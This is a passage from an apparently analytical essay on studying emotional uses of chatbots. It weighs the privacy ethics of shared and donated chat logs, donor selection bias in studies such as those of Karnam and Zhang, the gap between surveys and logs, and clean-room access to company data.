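The Post acknowledged that some people may not have known their conversations would be preserved publicly. Omar may have wanted only one other person to read his chat. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of donated histories, uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone disclosed it. By that standard, a chat shared with a sister does not become research material just because a stranger could open the link.

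Removing names does not fully protect people's privacy. According to Pascal's review, the Post's chats contained 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers, and one user seeking help with a police report about domestic threats gave their own name, their children's names and their address. A program can remove all of these and still leave enough to identify someone. For example, a small town may have only one nurse whose father died in March and who no longer speaks to her brother. Her chat also includes details about her brother, who never consented to sharing them. Exact quotations add to the risk because anyone can search for the words and may find the original page.

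*ShareChat* makes a reasonable case for collecting shared chats. The researchers did not bypass any login, a university ethics board approved the work, and they removed personal details in several languages. The licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids users to re-identify anyone. The results also serve the public interest, because companies hold nearly all the other evidence about what chatbots say to people in distress. Without public chats, outsiders would have little to compare with the companies' accounts.

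WildChat has clearer consent, because its users explicitly agreed that their data "may be published or shared". *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that some users still typed personal and sensitive information, and that even public material can harm people when the wrong audience sees it. Users may also not be thinking of that agreement when they write about their marriage a few days later.

How researchers use the chats matters at least as much as how they got them. Counting how many of 50,000 chats mention loneliness exposes almost nobody, but printing one person's account of a suicide attempt could expose them badly. Researchers can usually paraphrase such an account with little loss to the reader. Emotional chats need this care most, but paraphrasing them is also most likely to lose something, such as whether the person asked for advice or only wanted a reply.

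### Who donates their chat history?

Data donation removes the need to choose which chats to publish. *GPTFootprint* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT, in which the user clicks Export Data under Data Controls in Settings and receives an emailed link to a compressed folder with their chats in a file called conversations.json. If Omar donates the whole file, researchers receive his funeral speech along with his recipes and spreadsheets, and can calculate what share of his conversations were emotional. He can still delete chats before exporting or decline to donate.

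Most people given the chance to donate their chat histories seem to decline or not finish. In the study reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 2,884 people recruited through Prolific had used ChatGPT for at least a month and used it weekly, but only 767 of them finished and donated their history. The researchers then invited those donors back and received histories from 425. The paper describes the group in its final analysis as "multiply selected".

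The fullest comparison of donors with other users comes from a study of Character.AI, a companion app. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users and offered an extra $20 to anyone who would contribute chats, but only 237 did. These donors installed a browser extension, chose which conversations to share and could black out sensitive parts first.

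Donors differed from the others in ways that matter here. They were more willing to tell a chatbot about themselves, with odds of donating about 46% higher for each extra point on the study's scale of self-disclosure. Single people had about 49% higher odds of donating than people in relationships, and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate. Many would expect confiding users to hold back, but the people with the most emotional chats may be overrepresented among donors. (The paper is inconsistent about whether donors used the app more or less intensively than others. Its regression table shows less.)

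Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman model, which estimates each person's chance of donating chats from characteristics such as age and relationship status, then adjusts the later results for that chance. The model can't correct for anything the survey didn't measure or recover conversations that donors chose to leave out.

Other studies asked for complete histories. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Ammari, Chen and colleagues recruited undergraduates at one American university with flyers and paid them $10 each. Karnam and colleagues paid participants up to $12, depending on how many of their files they shared. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which came from workers on a site called Clickworker.

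| Study | Donors | Conversations | Who or what is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammari and colleagues | 36 students | 1,631, up to January 2024 | Non-students, and most later uses of ChatGPT |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 people in the US and four EU countries | 138,231, up to January 2026 | Light users, since donors needed 100 conversations and 90 days of activity |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 people in four countries | 202,590, up to February 2026 | People who don't do paid tasks online |
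| Zhang and colleagues | 237 Character.AI users | 4,664 sessions, up to January 2025 | Chats that donors chose not to give, and all general-purpose chatbots |

The student study is of little help in estimating emotional use. Its main categories, such as finding information and creating content, do not separate out emotional needs. Activity also fell during university holidays, so most of the chats were probably for coursework. The study collected no demographic information, which protected the students but prevents anyone from checking how they differed from their classmates.

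The data from Karnam and colleagues are more informative. In their data, 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, including requests for emotional support, relationship advice and ways of coping with anxiety. If the Post's 10% used the same definition, and these donors were typical, k would be about 1.8. Both assumptions are doubtful, but this estimate is a reason not to assume that shared chats exaggerate emotional use fivefold.

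The 5.7% estimate is also less precise than one from 138,231 independent conversations, because these came from only 300 people. Three donors with 1,000 conversations each, all about mental health, would account for 2.2 of the 5.7 percentage points. GPT-4o assigned the topics, and its labels were correct for about 70% of the 50 conversations checked.

Donated histories could help estimate k, because some donors also listed the conversations they had shared. Suppose a set of histories contains 3,000 emotional conversations, of which people shared 100, and 97,000 others, of which they shared 900. The sharing rates are 3.3% and 0.93%, so emotional chats were 3.6 times as likely to be shared. This would replace a guess about the first filter, Omar's decision to make a link, with a measurement, but it would not cover whether an archive found the link.

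Donating chats raises its own ethical problems. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told participants that they could not have their histories deleted later, because the researchers kept no link between people and their data. Keeping no link also protects donors from exposure. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, which collects chats through a browser extension, does let contributors click a button to withhold a conversation or ask for its removal later. As a result, the most private conversations are the most likely to be missing.

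The method in *GPTFootprint* might persuade more people to take part. *GPTFootprint* studied the environmental cost of chatbots. Participants loaded their own history into a small program that counted their queries, and they reported only the totals, so the researchers never saw a message. A similar program could classify each conversation as emotional or not and report only the two counts. But nobody could then check whether the classifier was right.

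### What surveys add to the logs

Linking people's survey answers to their own chats shows how much the two kinds of evidence differ. In the survey by Karnam and colleagues, 45% of donors said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while 10.1% of the conversations were about health. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations.

How common companionship appears also depends heavily on what people are asked. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick their main reason for using Character.AI, 11.8% chose companionship. When the same people described their relationship with their chatbot in a few words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers classified 80.3% of donated sessions as involving emotional or social support. A survey that asked only for the main reason would have made companionship look like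 a minority interest.

The last figure has a separate problem because many Character.AI chats are fiction. Zhang and colleagues give three examples of emotional support. In one, a user wants help to "carry on their legacy" and meet the demands of their role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a character in a story. Researchers could ask the user in a survey whether the fear was theirs or the character's, but they can't determine this from a log.

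Surveys linked to chat logs still depend on who agrees to both the survey and the use of their logs. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT voice users and the study of depression symptoms in donated histories both matched answers to real conversations, but they missed anyone who ignored the invitation. People in serious distress may be less likely to respond because they have little energy for a questionnaire, or more likely because they are glad that someone asked.

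### Letting outsiders into company data

Company logs don't depend on anyone's decision to share or donate, so they are the best source for determining k, but it is difficult to let outsiders use them without exposing users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* shows one way to do this. Rebecca Hicke of Cornell University did the research as an intern at Microsoft. Filters removed details such as phone numbers before she and her Microsoft co-author received the conversations, classifiers ran on secure systems, and the two reported only averages for groups of more than 200 people. Since they could not release the Copilot data, they repeated the analysis on WildChat and published the WildChat labels and the code.

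OpenAI's 2025 study with researchers from Harvard and Duke used what United Nations University describes as a clean room, a protected system that released results only for groups of at least 100 users. Such limits don't harm estimates of the overall share of emotional use but, largely by design, they would make it harder to study a small group, such as people in one town who write to ChatGPT about suicide.

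Outsiders who have only published totals can't undo the choices behind them. For its downloadable data, OpenAI switched from picking one message in each sampled conversation to sampling all messages equally, and it notes that this changed some of the shares. The switch probably raises the share of emotional use if emotional conversations tend to be longer. For example, if 2% of conversations are emotional and they average ten messages while the others average five, the first method gives 2% and the second 3.9%. A researcher with the underlying messages could calculate both.

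Research that depends on company access also has a selection problem, because the company decides who gets access and what they may study. An intern or co-author also has more reason than an outsider to avoid questions that could embarrass the company. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups is somewhat more independent, since the researchers do not work for the company, but Anthropic still chose the groups.

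The most helpful check on shared chats would be to compare them with unshared ones, which a company could do easily. OpenAI knows which conversations have share links, so it could run the same emotional classifier on random samples of shared and unshared chats and publish the percentage for each, without anyone having to read them.
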